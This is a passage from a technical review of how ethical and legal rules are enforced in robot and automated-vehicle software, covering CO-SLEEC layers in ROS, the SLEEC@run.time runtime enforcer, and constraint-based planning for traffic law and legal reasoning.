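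This loses much of the appeal of layers, which is that one layer can hold variants of many methods. An "undressed" layer could change how the robot handles the curtains, the bedroom door and its own camera. In CO-SLEEC, a layer belongs to a single exception in a single rule, so three rules that mention undressing need three layers with the same test. For one rule, I don't think the layers do anything that a careful chain of if-statements couldn't, except let the developer keep the conditions out of the code that moves the curtains. Experts can then revise a condition without reading that code, and the same software can evaluate every rule.

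### On the robot

Casadei and colleagues built CO-SLEEC for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which a robot's software runs as separate programs called *nodes*. Nodes exchange messages through named channels called *topics*. One node might publish camera detections to a topic that any other node can subscribe to.

A robot's mission is a collection of tasks, each with its own node. If a rule applies to a task, the developer writes the default behaviour and its variants in that task's node. CO-SLEEC supplies a manager module. Its *context listener* node monitors the context and, when it changes, starts a new evaluation of the relevant rules. Its *layer manager* then determines which layers should be on and activates them. The task nodes read the set of active layers, and when a trigger occurs, the matching version of the method runs.

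Casadei and colleagues implement this in two reusable Python libraries, described in their longer paper of the same year. One parses the written rules into the elements that the layers need, and the other connects the result to ROS. The split matches the division of work between domain experts, who write the rules and need no programming skills, and developers, who write the nodes.

Because the nodes run separately, the order in which messages arrive matters. Suppose the user takes off their shirt and immediately asks the robot to open the curtains. If speech recognition is faster than clothing recognition, the request arrives while every layer is still off, and the robot opens the curtains. Running the tests when the method is called, as PyContext does, would remove any delay between a change in the stored context and a change of layer, but it would not help if the stored context was out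 of date. A developer could make the method wait for a camera image taken after the request, but the robot would then respond more slowly.

A similar problem can occur at startup. No layer is on until the robot first evaluates the rules, so a call before then would run the base version. For the curtain rule, the base version can expose someone, so the robot should not accept requests until it has evaluated that rule.

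Sharing one set of active layers among all the nodes avoids a known difficulty with layers in event-driven programs. *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (2025) describes an object that registers to be notified of future events while certain layers are on. The event may arrive in another thread, a part of the program that runs in parallel, where those layers are off. The programmer then has to record which layers each object was using and turn them on again, which is unnecessary when the layers are shared. But Salvaneschi and colleagues warn that a shared layer can change unexpectedly while another thread is in the middle of its work.

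### Whether the right behaviour runs

Casadei and colleagues evaluated CO-SLEEC for correctness, efficiency and maintainability in scenarios with assistive robots that provide several services. Correctness is the most important of these. They write that running the version in the active layer ensures that the robot conforms to the intended semantics of the rules, but this is true only if each version does what its clause requires. If the developer forgets the warning in layer 2, the manager will still select the right layer for an undressed and highly distressed user, but the robot will break the rule.

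A missing variant could be worse than a faulty one. In an ordinary layered language, a call runs the base version if no active layer contains a variant of the method. If a developer set up layer 1 but never wrote the refusal, the robot would therefore open the curtains in front of an undressed user, with no error message. The *proceed* command carries a similar risk. It is useful in layer 2, where "warn the user, then proceed" reuses the code that opens the curtains, but a stray *proceed* in layer 1 would make the robot explain why the curtains must stay shut and then open them. A library could guard against missing variants by refusing to start unless every exception has its own version of the method, but only a test or a careful reader would catch a stray *proceed*.

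Speed should matter less for a robot like this. Salvaneschi and colleagues note that libraries which add layers to an existing language often change how the language handles method calls, and that this tends to be slow. They report a significant speed-up when one Java version of the technique moved from a library to a compiler. But curtains take several seconds to open, and the rule requires checking only two conditions, so any delay from the layers is unlikely to be noticeable. Speed would matter more for a robot that had to choose a behaviour many times a second.

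How easy the code is to maintain depends partly on where the developer keeps the versions of a method. Salvaneschi and colleagues compare two arrangements. Keeping all the versions in one place lets a reader see everything the method might do. For example, a reader could check the three versions of the curtain method against the three clauses of the rule. If each layer has its own file, a developer can add a layer without editing the existing files.

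Some changes to a rule are better made by editing an existing condition than by adding a layer. Townsend and colleagues mention a further exception, under which the robot may open the curtains at night when the lights are off. The team can include it by changing the first condition from "undressed" to "undressed, unless it is night and the lights are off", so that the default covers the dark bedroom. Adding a third exception with its own layer would not work. On the nested reading, an exception at the end of the rule counts only if the user is both undressed and highly distressed, and the robot already opens the curtains in that case. Putting the new exception between the other two would help an undressed but calm user in a dark room, but distress would then count only in the dark, so the robot would refuse an undressed and highly distressed user in daylight.

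### After the method has started

Choosing a method determines only what the robot starts to do. If the user undresses when the curtains are half open, layer 1 comes on, but the base version is already running and will finish unless the developer has written something to stop it. Some languages deliberately let the running version finish. In JCop, an extension of Java that Salvaneschi and colleagues describe, a condition can turn on a layer for a method call, and the program doesn't check the condition again until that call has finished. This keeps the behaviour consistent, but the context can change during a slow movement, which is also the drawback of York's single check.

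One remedy is to divide the movement into short steps, each with its own method call. The base version of a step would move the curtains ten centimetres, and the version in the "undressed" layer would stop the motor. *Multi-Dimensional Context-Oriented Programming with a Lightweight Domain Specific Language* (2026) describes a library for the programming language Julia that can insert context-dependent code at any point inside a base method. A developer could instead use this to put a privacy check halfway through the movement.

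The mechanism in *Push-based Reactive Layer Activation in Context-Oriented Programming* (2017) fits the problem better. The programmer writes a condition on sensor values and a transition process that runs as soon as the condition becomes true, without waiting for the next method call. When the user undresses, one transition could stop the motor and close the curtains. When a refusal leaves the user highly distressed, another could open the curtains without a second request. But the mapping from SLEEC rules to layers has no element for transitions, so stakeholders would have to specify each one separately.

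CO-SLEEC also has no effect on code that never calls the layered method. When the robot refuses to open the curtains, the method simply doesn't start the motor. If a cleaning task in another node opens the curtains to reach the windowsill while the user is still undressed, the layers don't prevent it, because that task sends its own command to the motor. The developer could route every curtain movement through a single method with its own rule, but would have to change each node that moves the curtains. That may be impossible if another company supplied the cleaning software without its source code.

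## A separate program that enforces the rules

A team that cannot edit the cleaning software can put the rules in its own program, which then gives the robot orders. Software engineers call this *runtime enforcement*. Unlike a monitor, which only reports that a system has departed from its specification, an enforcer also corrects it. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) outlined such an enforcer for SLEEC rules, called SLEEC@run.time, with York's firefighting drone as the example. The same researchers built and tested it for the rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. The enforcer needs one interface to read what the robot perceives and another to give it tasks, but not the source code of the robot's other programs.

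### One pass through the loop

SLEEC@run.time follows a standard design for self-adapting software called MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over shared knowledge. The knowledge here is mainly the formal rules. One of them covers snacks. If a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat at the moment, unless their glucose is low, in which case it gives them a snack that their diet allows and informs the nurse. Suppose a patient with low glucose asks for a biscuit at eleven in the morning:

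1. The enforcer monitors the robot's speech recognition and the patient's smartwatch, and turns their data into conditions. "Asks for food" and "low glucose" are true, and "mealtime" is false.
2. Because a condition has changed, the enforcer runs the formal rules for one step. This is the analysis, which finds the active clause of each rule that applies.
3. The same step produces the plan, which is a list of obligations. Here the robot must give the patient a snack and inform the nurse.
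4. To execute the plan, the enforcer translates each obligation into tasks the robot can perform, and sends them to the robot's *behaviour manager*, the part of its own software that schedules tasks.

The third step is not planning in the usual sense, because the stakeholders chose the response when they wrote the rule. SLEEC@run.time builds on an enforcer for medical devices that Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2023) describe in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties*. They preferred responses worked out in advance because a device may not have time to search for one.

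Conditions can change one at a time, and each change starts a new step. If the patient's request reaches the enforcer before the latest glucose reading does, the enforcer first tells the robot to explain why the patient can't eat. The robot provides the snack only if the reading arrives while the enforcer still counts the request as current. CO-SLEEC has the same weakness when a request arrives before the camera's data.

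### The rules as a state machine

The formal rules are written as an *abstract state machine*. Each state of this machine is a collection of data, which might include the time of day, the room temperature and the obligations that currently apply. An ordinary finite state machine instead has a fixed list of states, such as "idle" and "training". The abstract state machine changes its data with rules of the form "if this condition holds, set these values". In each step, it tests all its rules against the same state and makes all the resulting changes at once.

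ASMETA, a set of tools for such machines, can both analyse a model and run it. The enforcer therefore runs the same model that the designers checked beforehand, and nobody has to translate the rules a second time into ordinary code. Slightly simplified, the snack rule looks like this:

```
if asksForFood and not mealtime and not lowGlucose
    then oblige explain
if asksForFood and not mealtime and lowGlucose
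    then oblige giveSnack and informNurse
```

The condition after each "if" is a *guard*. The guards are mutually exclusive, so no state satisfies both. If the first guard left out "not lowGlucose", a patient with low glucose would receive a refusal and a snack in the same step.

When a rule has several exceptions, the guards follow the nested reading. De Sanctis and colleagues encoded the drone's Rule4 this way, although they took the rule from the York group, whose semantics uses the last-match reading. The published rule therefore has two formal versions, which give different results when it is hot and nobody is nearby.

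The guards are mutually exclusive only within a single rule. The program runs every rule at each step, so several rules can impose obligations at once. Each obligation has its own true-or-false value, so nothing in the data prevents "open the door" and "close the door" from both being true. The designers add an *invariant*, a statement that must hold in every state, to forbid such pairs, but it covers only the pairs that somebody thought to list.

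A related enforcer for simulated motorway driving avoids this particular problem. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues gave their machine a single output, the car's next action. Two rules that required different actions would assign different values to that output, so the designers had to make the guards exclusive across rules as well. For instance, when the car is too close to the one in front and the lane to its right is free, it changes lane instead of braking.

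### Overriding the robot's plans

When the enforcer sends tasks, the behaviour manager runs them instead of tasks it had already planned. The robot's own software still computes how to move the arms and wheels.

*Runtime Enforcement* describes the rules as a layer that constrains the robot's mission without replacing it. However, several of the default obligations, such as delivering lunch or showing the next exercise, are mission tasks themselves. A team has to decide whether the mission software or the enforcer is responsible for delivering lunch. Otherwise, the patient might get two meals or none.

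SLEEC@run.time can override a robot's plan, but it responds to changes in the conditions it monitors rather than checking every action before it happens. If the cleaning task opens the curtains in front of an undressed user, the enforcer can intervene only if a rule covers that situation, and by the time it does, the curtains may already be moving. Arkin's ethical governor, by contrast, stood between the decision and the hardware, so it could block a forbidden action. The enforcer that Bombarda and colleagues built likewise replaces an unsafe driving action before the car carries it out.

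Exceptions that require the robot to do nothing need particular care. In the drone model, an exception with no substitute action becomes a command called "skip", which leaves the machine's data unchanged, so the enforcer sends nothing and the drone carries on with its existing plans. This is correct when the exception means only that the rule doesn't apply. But one rehabilitation rule has the robot encourage a tired patient unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence, in which case the robot must do nothing. If a developer also encoded that exception as "skip", and the robot's training program had already scheduled encouragement, the patient would hear it anyway.

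### Waiting for a stable state

A robot cannot always switch tasks immediately. If it is carrying a tray of food when a new obligation arrives, it should put the tray down first. *Runtime Enforcement* therefore requires the robot to be in a *quiescent* state, one in which its software can safely change behaviour, before it starts the enforced tasks. Being quiescent does not mean that the robot is acting ethically, because it may be standing idle while a patient urgently needs help.

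The idea comes from Kramer and Magee's research on updating software while it runs. In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues argued that Kramer and Magee's condition was stricter than necessary and disrupted the running application too much, and they proposed a weaker one.

Waiting until the robot is quiescent may defeat the purpose of the rule. Suppose the user undresses while the curtains are opening, and a rule requires the robot to stop. The order takes effect at once if the motor can stop safely at any point, but too late if the robot counts as quiescent only when the movement is complete. Someone therefore has to specify the safe stopping points of each task, and *Runtime Enforcement* doesn't list them for the rehabilitation robot.

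Earlier enforcers dealt with this in different ways. Bonfanti and colleagues tested theirs on a medicine dispenser and a mechanical ventilator. They froze the dispenser while the enforcer worked out what to do about a late pill, because a few seconds' delay does no harm there. A ventilator can't be paused, so it kept running during the check, and they acknowledge that a violation could happen before a slow enforcer responds. In the driving simulation, the enforcer doesn't intervene until a lane change is complete.

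Bonfanti and colleagues also planned for lost data. If the ventilator's signals stop arriving, it switches to a safe mode that lets the patient breathe through relief valves. *Runtime Enforcement* describes no equivalent safe mode for a robot that loses contact with its enforcer, although the two ran on separate computers connected by Wi-Fi in its tests. If the robot's mission software kept running after the connection was lost, the robot would be working with nothing to enforce its rules.

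### Replacing rules while the robot runs

The enforcer loads the rules from a separate file, so an administrator can upload a new version without stopping or rebuilding the rest of the system. Bonfanti and colleagues designed their framework so that people could change some safety conditions during operation, but described changing the corrective rules as an open challenge.

Uploading a new rule file is enough to change a rule if the software can already detect the rule's conditions and carry out its actions. For example, lowering the threshold for "too warm" from 26 °C to 24 °C requires only a new file, because the threshold is in the formal model. For a rule that depends on whether a visitor is in the room, a developer would also have to program the monitoring software to recognise visitors. Similarly, a rule that requires a new action needs new instructions in the software that carries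 out obligations.

An upload could also arrive in the middle of a task. If a new rule file removed snacks from the permitted responses while the robot was fetching one, the team would have to decide whether the robot should finish the errand. The researchers loaded each rule set before running its test cases, so they did not test this situation.

*Runtime Enforcement* suggests that teams could use uploads to adapt the rules to individual users as well as to new settings. This goes beyond the shorter paper, in which De Sanctis and colleagues say that SLEEC rules reflect socially recognised values and do not encode personal preferences. The rehabilitation rules are the same for every patient, but some of their exceptions already depend on what the patient prefers, such as exercising in silence.

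### Respectful, critical and disregarding states

*Runtime Enforcement* also defines what enforcement should achieve. It considers all the ethically relevant facts about the robot and its surroundings, and sorts the possible states into three regions. Each region has a general definition and a definition in terms of the rules:

| Region | General definition | In terms of the rules |
|---|---|---|
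| Ethics-respectful | The robot's behaviour satisfies the ethical principles of the people it deals with | No rule applies |
| Ethics-critical | The behaviour may be unacceptable, but the robot can correct it | At least one rule applies |
| Ethics-disregarding | The behaviour is unacceptable and the robot cannot return to an ethical state | There are no rules, the rules are incomplete, or the robot does not fulfil its obligations |

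The enforcer is meant to return the robot from the critical region to the respectful region. A system is *ethics enforceable* if, after any change of state, some set of obligations would return it to the respectful region.

Bonfanti and colleagues used a similar division for medical devices, but started from separate safety statements, such as "two interfering medicines are never taken at overlapping times". One can check such a statement without knowing the enforcer's corrective rules. SLEEC@run.time uses the rules themselves to identify respectful states, so the two definitions in the table are not equivalent.

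The first difficulty, which *Runtime Enforcement* acknowledges, is that "no rule applies" implies that all is well only if the rule set is complete. Without that assumption, a robot with no rules would always be in the respectful region. The enforcer can't check the assumption, because it can't distinguish a situation that the rule writers forgot from one that needs no rule.

The rehabilitation rules seem to have such a gap around lunch. The robot reminds patients to eat between 12:30 and 1:00 pm. If a patient with diabetes misses lunch and asks for food at 1:10 pm, the snack rule requires the robot to explain why they can't eat at the moment, unless their glucose is already low. No other rule then requires the robot to find out whether they have eaten.

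Even when the rules are complete, a rule can apply in a situation that isn't ethically doubtful. For example, a patient who is ready for lunch triggers the rule for delivering it, which puts the robot in the ethics-critical region.

Fulfilling an obligation may also leave the rule's conditions unchanged. Another rehabilitation rule covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm for exercise. If the robot has asked to keep the door open and the patient has refused, it must close the door and alert the nurse. Doing so changes none of these conditions, so the rule still applies and the state is still critical by the definition, even though the robot has done everything required. Similarly, alerting the nurse is the right response when a patient is hurt during training, but the injury remains until somebody treats it.

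A rule can also stop applying while the problem continues. The training rules apply only during training. If the robot suspends the session because of an injury, and this ends training time, the rule about injuries no longer applies. If no other rule applies, the state counts as respectful even though the nurse has not yet arrived.

A better definition would call a state respectful when the robot has no unfulfilled obligations. The robot would have done its part once it had closed the door and alerted the nurse, whether or not the conditions had changed. The enforcer would have to remember which obligations the robot had fulfilled and what had triggered each one. The definition would still describe only the robot's conduct, not the patient's welfare, and would still need a complete rule set.

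The disregarding region has a similar mismatch. Its general definition requires that there be no way to return from it, but a robot that fails to inform the nurse can often still do so a minute later, and people can add a missing rule.

### The experiments

To test whether the enforcer selects the right obligations, the researchers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the rehabilitation rules. In all 750, the enforcer's output matched the obligations they worked out from the formal meaning of the rules.

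The expected answers and the enforcer's answers come from the same semantics, so the test shows that the software executes the rules faithfully, but not that the rules are good. Separate evidence comes from earlier interviews in which four experts reviewed the rules.

*Runtime Enforcement* also concludes from the 750 matches that the enforcer always brings the robot back to the ethics-respectful region, but the experiment doesn't support this. A test program simulated both the robot's perception and its actions, so the actions had no real effects, such as a door closing or a nurse coming. The researchers compared lists of obligations and tasks, not the situations that would have resulted.

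Bombarda and colleagues' driving experiment was a more independent test because they counted crashes. They used some AI drivers trained to drive normally and others trained to cause collisions. Without the enforcer, 210 of 400 simulated drives ended in a crash, compared with one of 800 with it. The drivers trained to crash account for 200 of the 210, so the results for the normal drivers are more relevant. Those drivers crashed in 10 of 200 drives without the enforcer and in none of 400 with it.

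Measuring outcomes also showed that cautious rules can greatly reduce how far the driver gets. On a single-lane road, with one decision per second, the normal driver never crashed even without the enforcer, and it covered 0.97 km on average. Under the most cautious set of rules, it covered only 0.08 km. Checking the enforcer's output against its own rules would not have shown this. A similar test for the rehabilitation robot might count how often an injured patient got help, or ask people who had not seen the rules what the robot should do in each case.

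#### Delay

The researchers also measured how long the resulting obligation took to reach the robot after a simulated change in conditions. The mean was 76.1 milliseconds and the maximum was 104. This is short compared with the time a robot needs to speak or cross a room, but it excludes the time needed to recognise a real situation and to act on the obligation.

Running the abstract state machine took only 1.68 of those milliseconds on average. Most of the delay came from passing data between programs and preparing each request. One component sometimes took longer than the maximum recorded for the whole system, up to 297 milliseconds. This is possible because the researchers measured the total only when an obligation reached the robot, and most changes of condition produced none. Most of the slow steps occurred just after the software started.

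The test program ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. *Runtime Enforcement* calls this a worst case because the computer is limited. But the enforcer ran on a powerful workstation, so the result doesn't show how fast it would be on the robot's own hardware. The paper also reports a mean delay of 0.113 milliseconds for 250 cases on a laptop. This should presumably be 0.113 seconds, since the state machine alone took longer than 0.113 milliseconds on the workstation.

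To see how the delay grows, the researchers generated 110 artificial rule sets, with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. They ran 50 random cases on each, 5,500 in total. The state machine's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses (the fitted exponent was 2.07), so a step takes about four times as long when the number of clauses doubles. The state machine took less than 300 milliseconds in about half of the rule sets.

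Rule sets of realistic size are much too small for this to matter. The rehabilitation robot has nine rules with 23 clauses in total, and artificial sets of similar size took about 3 milliseconds. A published set for a car has 39 rules, and artificial sets close to that size took 15 milliseconds. The timings are less informative about rules with very many exceptions, because the last exceptions are rarely reached. If each condition is true half the time, a rule with 20 clauses reaches its last exception only about once in a million cases.

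#### A humanoid robot, without deadlines

Finally, the researchers connected the enforcer to ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. They combined ARI's existing abilities into one module for each obligation, which the enforcer could start by sending a message. They then tried the rule about encouragement during training. Pictures in GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package* show ARI demonstrating jumping jacks and push-ups, offering the user a choice on its screen, and suspending the session. The demonstration shows that the enforcer can control a real robot, but it covered only one rule and was not a trial with patients.

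The ARI prototype does not yet enforce time constraints. The formal model can attach a delay or a deadline to an obligation, along with a fallback if the robot misses the deadline, but the software that starts ARI's tasks has no timers for them. For example, the encouragement rule's default is to show the next exercise after a minute's rest, but the software can't yet enforce that rest. The lack of timers could do more harm in the mealtime rules, which require the robot to gently wake a sleeping patient within five minutes or else alert the nurse. Without a timer, the robot can't tell when the five minutes have passed, so it never alerts the nurse for that reason.

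The researchers plan to use the waiting and timeout functions of ARI's software for this. They will also have to decide what the timer should do if the patient starts exercising again during the wait, which the rule leaves unclear. *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule format with an "unless–until" clause that suspends a rule temporarily. A team could use such a clause to suspend the rule while the patient exercises, but the software would also have to cancel the timer already running.

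## Rules as constraints on planning and motion

CO-SLEEC's layers and the SLEEC@run.time enforcer both carry out a response that someone wrote into the rule. Another approach uses rules that define only what is unacceptable, such as having the curtains open while the user is undressed, and leaves the response to the robot. A *planner*, software that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, must then find a way to do the job within those limits. A cleaning robot might dust the windowsill from behind the closed curtains, or clean the kitchen until the user is dressed, without anyone having listed either option in advance.

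A planner can apply a rule as a *hard constraint*, which removes every plan that breaks the rule, or as a *soft constraint*, which adds a penalty to such plans. The robot may still choose a penalized plan if the alternatives are worse. Hard constraints can leave the robot with no plan. Soft constraints avoid this, but someone has to decide how large each penalty should be.

The institutions framework of Tomic and colleagues was an early version of this approach, which treats compliance as a constraint-satisfaction problem. The framework describes events as a *trajectory*, which gives the value of every relevant fact at each moment, such as where the ball is and whether a robot is shooting. A norm becomes a condition on trajectories once it is grounded in a real scene. For example, "The customer pays before the waiter serves the food" excludes every trajectory in which the waiter serves the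 food before the customer pays. Any trajectory that meets all the conditions is acceptable, whichever route the waiter takes to the table.

### Keeping a safe distance

Researchers have taken this approach furthest with traffic law. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates rules for German motorways into formulas, based on German and international traffic law and court decisions. It first states each rule in plain language so that lawyers can check it. One rule requires an automated car to stay far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid a collision even if that vehicle suddenly stops. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has three seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore a safe distance.

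With shortened names, the formula is:

```
G( (same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3](cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in)))
   → safe_distance )
```

G means "at every time point", as in FRET's formulas. O[0,3] means "at some point in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous time point", so the expression in the innermost brackets is true only when a cut-in begins. The car must therefore keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. The exception has no substitute action and becomes an extra condition on the trigger.

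The formula is slightly more lenient than the plain-language rule, which excuses the car only if the cut-in *causes* the short gap. If a van moves into the lane at a safe distance and the automated car then speeds up until it is too close, the car does not violate the formula until the three seconds are over.

The safe distance depends on both vehicles' speeds:

d = v²/2a − v′²/2a′ + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, a is its maximum deceleration and t is its reaction time. The speed and maximum deceleration of the vehicle ahead are v′ and a′. The first two terms give the difference between the braking distances, and the last is the distance the car travels before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues set a to 10 m/s², a′ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds.

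If the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a van doing 20 m/s cuts in 20 metres ahead, the safe distance is 45 − 19 + 9 = 35 metres, so the gap is much too short. The car can comply without dropping back to 35 metres. If it brakes at 5 m/s² for two seconds, it slows to the van's speed. The gap shrinks to 10 metres, but the safe distance shrinks to about 7, so the car complies with a second to spare. It could also change lanes. The formula allows either, whereas the motorway enforcer that Bombarda and colleagues built had a rule that specified which to do.

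Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% kept the safe distance, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. The distance rule is lenient for human drivers because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer. It requires a gap of 11 metres between two vehicles travelling at 108 km/h, and a reaction time of one second would raise this to 32 metres. A car that treats these rules as hard constraints will therefore drive differently from much of the traffic around it, although Maierhofer and colleagues argue that its faster reactions can still let it fit in with the flow.

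### Repairing a plan that breaks the rule

Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, use the same rule as a hard constraint. Their software monitors the path that the car's ordinary planner proposes and repairs it if it would break a rule. For the safe-distance rule, it considers four ways of complying:

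- keep a safe distance
- don't be behind the other vehicle
- don't be in the same lane
- be within three seconds of the start of a cut-in

A logic solver picks a condition to change, starting with those that seem easiest. The software then estimates the latest moment the car can leave its original path and still comply, and works out which positions the car can reach from there without breaking the rule. If there are none, the solver tries another option. Otherwise, an optimiser finds a smooth path through those positions, and the software checks the path against the rule before the car uses it.

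Splitting the rule like this can exclude some lawful plans, because a plan has to satisfy the same option throughout. The car behind the van relied on the cut-in exemption at first and on its distance later, so neither option held for the whole plan. Lin and colleagues recover some of these plans by dropping the requirement during part of the plan.

In tests on recorded traffic, repair succeeded in 98.5% of cases involving the safe-distance and speed-limit rules, but in 75% of those involving a more complex rule about priority at junctions. In one motorway example, repair took 127 milliseconds, while two methods that planned a new path from scratch took 1.4 to 1.7 seconds.

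This kind of checking does not depend on how the original plan was made. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the safe-distance rule to driving decisions proposed by a large language model. It keeps the rule out of the prompt, where the model might interpret it differently. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should state traffic rules explicitly in one place instead of scattering them through a vehicle's software.

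### When no plan satisfies every rule

If repair fails, the car can perform a fail-safe manoeuvre or choose the plan that breaks the rules least. The second option requires deciding which rules matter most. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) rank twelve requirements for a car in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. The safe-distance rule comes fifth, below avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances but above staying in lane and keeping to a schedule. In their version, the exemption after a cut-in lasts two seconds (ten time steps of 0.2 seconds) instead of three.

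The ranking is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares two plans on the most important requirement and looks at the next one only if they tie. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, and rank avoiding a collision above making progress, and progress above staying in lane. Higher numbers mean worse violations:

| Plan | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Out of lane (0–3) | Score |
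|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 times the first number, plus 4 times the second, plus the third. The two lower-ranked requirements can add at most 27, so no amount of progress or lane-keeping can make up for a collision. The planner can therefore follow the ranking by minimising this single score.

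This works only because each violation has a limited number of levels. The levels also prevent tiny differences from determining which plan is chosen. With exact measurements, a plan that scored 3.005 on one requirement would beat a plan that scored 3.006, even if it did far worse on every lower-priority requirement.

A common alternative is to optimise for the most important requirement first, then treat that result as a hard constraint while optimising for the next. When Halder and colleagues tried this on 1,750 traffic scenarios, it failed to find a plan in 51.3% of them. In principle a suitable plan always exists, since the plan from the previous stage meets all the constraints so far, but the random search didn't find one. The single-score method was also faster, taking 0.38 seconds on average instead of 4.9.

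At one simulated junction, the car moved right to make way for an ambulance, although the printed ambulance rule has it shift left. It later braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or a verification system approve any deliberate rule violation before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

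The law doesn't always provide a complete ranking of duties. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and also turn to starboard for one crossing its path. The rules don't specify which duty takes priority. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows duties to remain unranked. One plan counts as at least as good as another if, for every requirement on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. If neither plan meets this test against the other, a ship's operator can use private preferences to choose between them without overriding the legal order.

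Lercher and colleagues tested their software on seven encounters with up to four vessels. For every violation, the software could show either that a duty of higher or unranked priority had forced it or that no available manoeuvre would have satisfied the rule.

### Legal reasoning with a learned world model

The traffic formulas already refer to positions and speeds. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) start instead with legal conclusions such as "forbidden" and "permitted", and study how to turn them into limits on motion. In their simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube has to reach the cell opposite its starting point, but the law normally forbids the centre cell.

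The laws are written in *defeasible deontic logic*, which combines rules that other rules can defeat with operators for obligation and permission. An exception is a separate rule, and whoever writes the rules specifies which one takes priority. For example, one rule bans the cube from the centre, another permits it there when a sign is green, and the second defeats the first. This avoids having to work out how nested "unless" clauses fit together.

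The robot must push the cube to a yellow check-in cell before it can get a green sign. If the cube has already been through the centre, the sign turns red instead and the robot must stop. A contrary-to-duty obligation also requires a cube that is in the centre illegally to leave.

The robot repeats the following steps:

1. A *world model*, a neural network that predicts what the scene will look like after a given push, processes the camera image.
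2. Small additional models called *probes* read the cube's position and the sign's colour from the world model's internal data.
3. The legal logic uses these facts to work out what the law forbids, permits and requires.
4. The planner grows a tree of possible plans, each up to three pushes long, and checks where each push would leave the cube.
5. The robot makes the first push of the best plan it has found and starts again.

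Only some legal conclusions, such as the ban on the centre, rule out plans. The duties to check in and to leave the centre instead give the planner new goals.

Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the robot, with 400 runs each:

| Treatment of the ban | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 66% | 66% |
| Soft constraint | 96% | 45% |
| Ignored | almost 100% | 11% |

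The penalty for breaking the soft constraint was fairly small. Each violation counted as much as 6.7 centimetres of distance between the cube and its goal, so the robot would cross the centre if doing so brought the cube more than 6.7 centimetres closer per violation.

The hard constraint still failed in about a third of the runs, because the planner can remove only plans it predicts will break the law. With the cube's true positions instead of predictions, the robot complied in 93% of runs. The predictions were off by 3.1 centimetres on average, while a cube in the middle of a neighbouring cell is only about 2.2 centimetres from the forbidden one. For one push in a hundred, the prediction was off by at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell. The hard-constraint robot also concluded 129 times that it had to move the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't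 there.

When the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger than it was, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the robot also reached its goal more often.

### One ban with several physical meanings

"The cube must not be in the centre cell" sounds precise, but it leaves open which part of the cube counts and when. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs of the hard-constraint robot under four interpretations. These are the percentages that complied:

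| What must stay out | Throughout the movement | Only when the cube is at rest |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The robot's behaviour is the same in all four cases, yet its compliance varies by 32 percentage points. The figures do not show how the robot would have behaved if the planner had enforced a different interpretation, because the researchers didn't repeat the runs.

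Waldner and colleagues point out that a legislator drafting this rule would never see the choice, which appeared only when engineers had to enforce it. They suggest that each rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind. If "keep the curtains shut" became a constraint, someone would likewise have to decide whether a two-centimetre gap counts as shut, and whether the robot may briefly part the curtains to clean behind them.

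### Adding a rule during a task

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a law after the robot had started working. The law required the robot to return the cube to its starting cell whenever the sign was white, and they turned the sign white as they added it. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs. In 112 of these, the robot had been allowed to have the cube there because the sign was green, so the change made a previously permitted action the cause of a violation.

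The duty to leave the centre brought the cube into a legal cell by the next time step in 114 of these 152 runs. The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs. The probes could already recognise a white sign, but a new law about something the robot could not yet detect would also need another probe, just as it would need new software in SLEEC@run.time.

The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, but the planner took 12.5 seconds per push. That delay is acceptable for pushing a cube on a simulated table but far too long for a robot moving among people.

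### Planned and fixed responses

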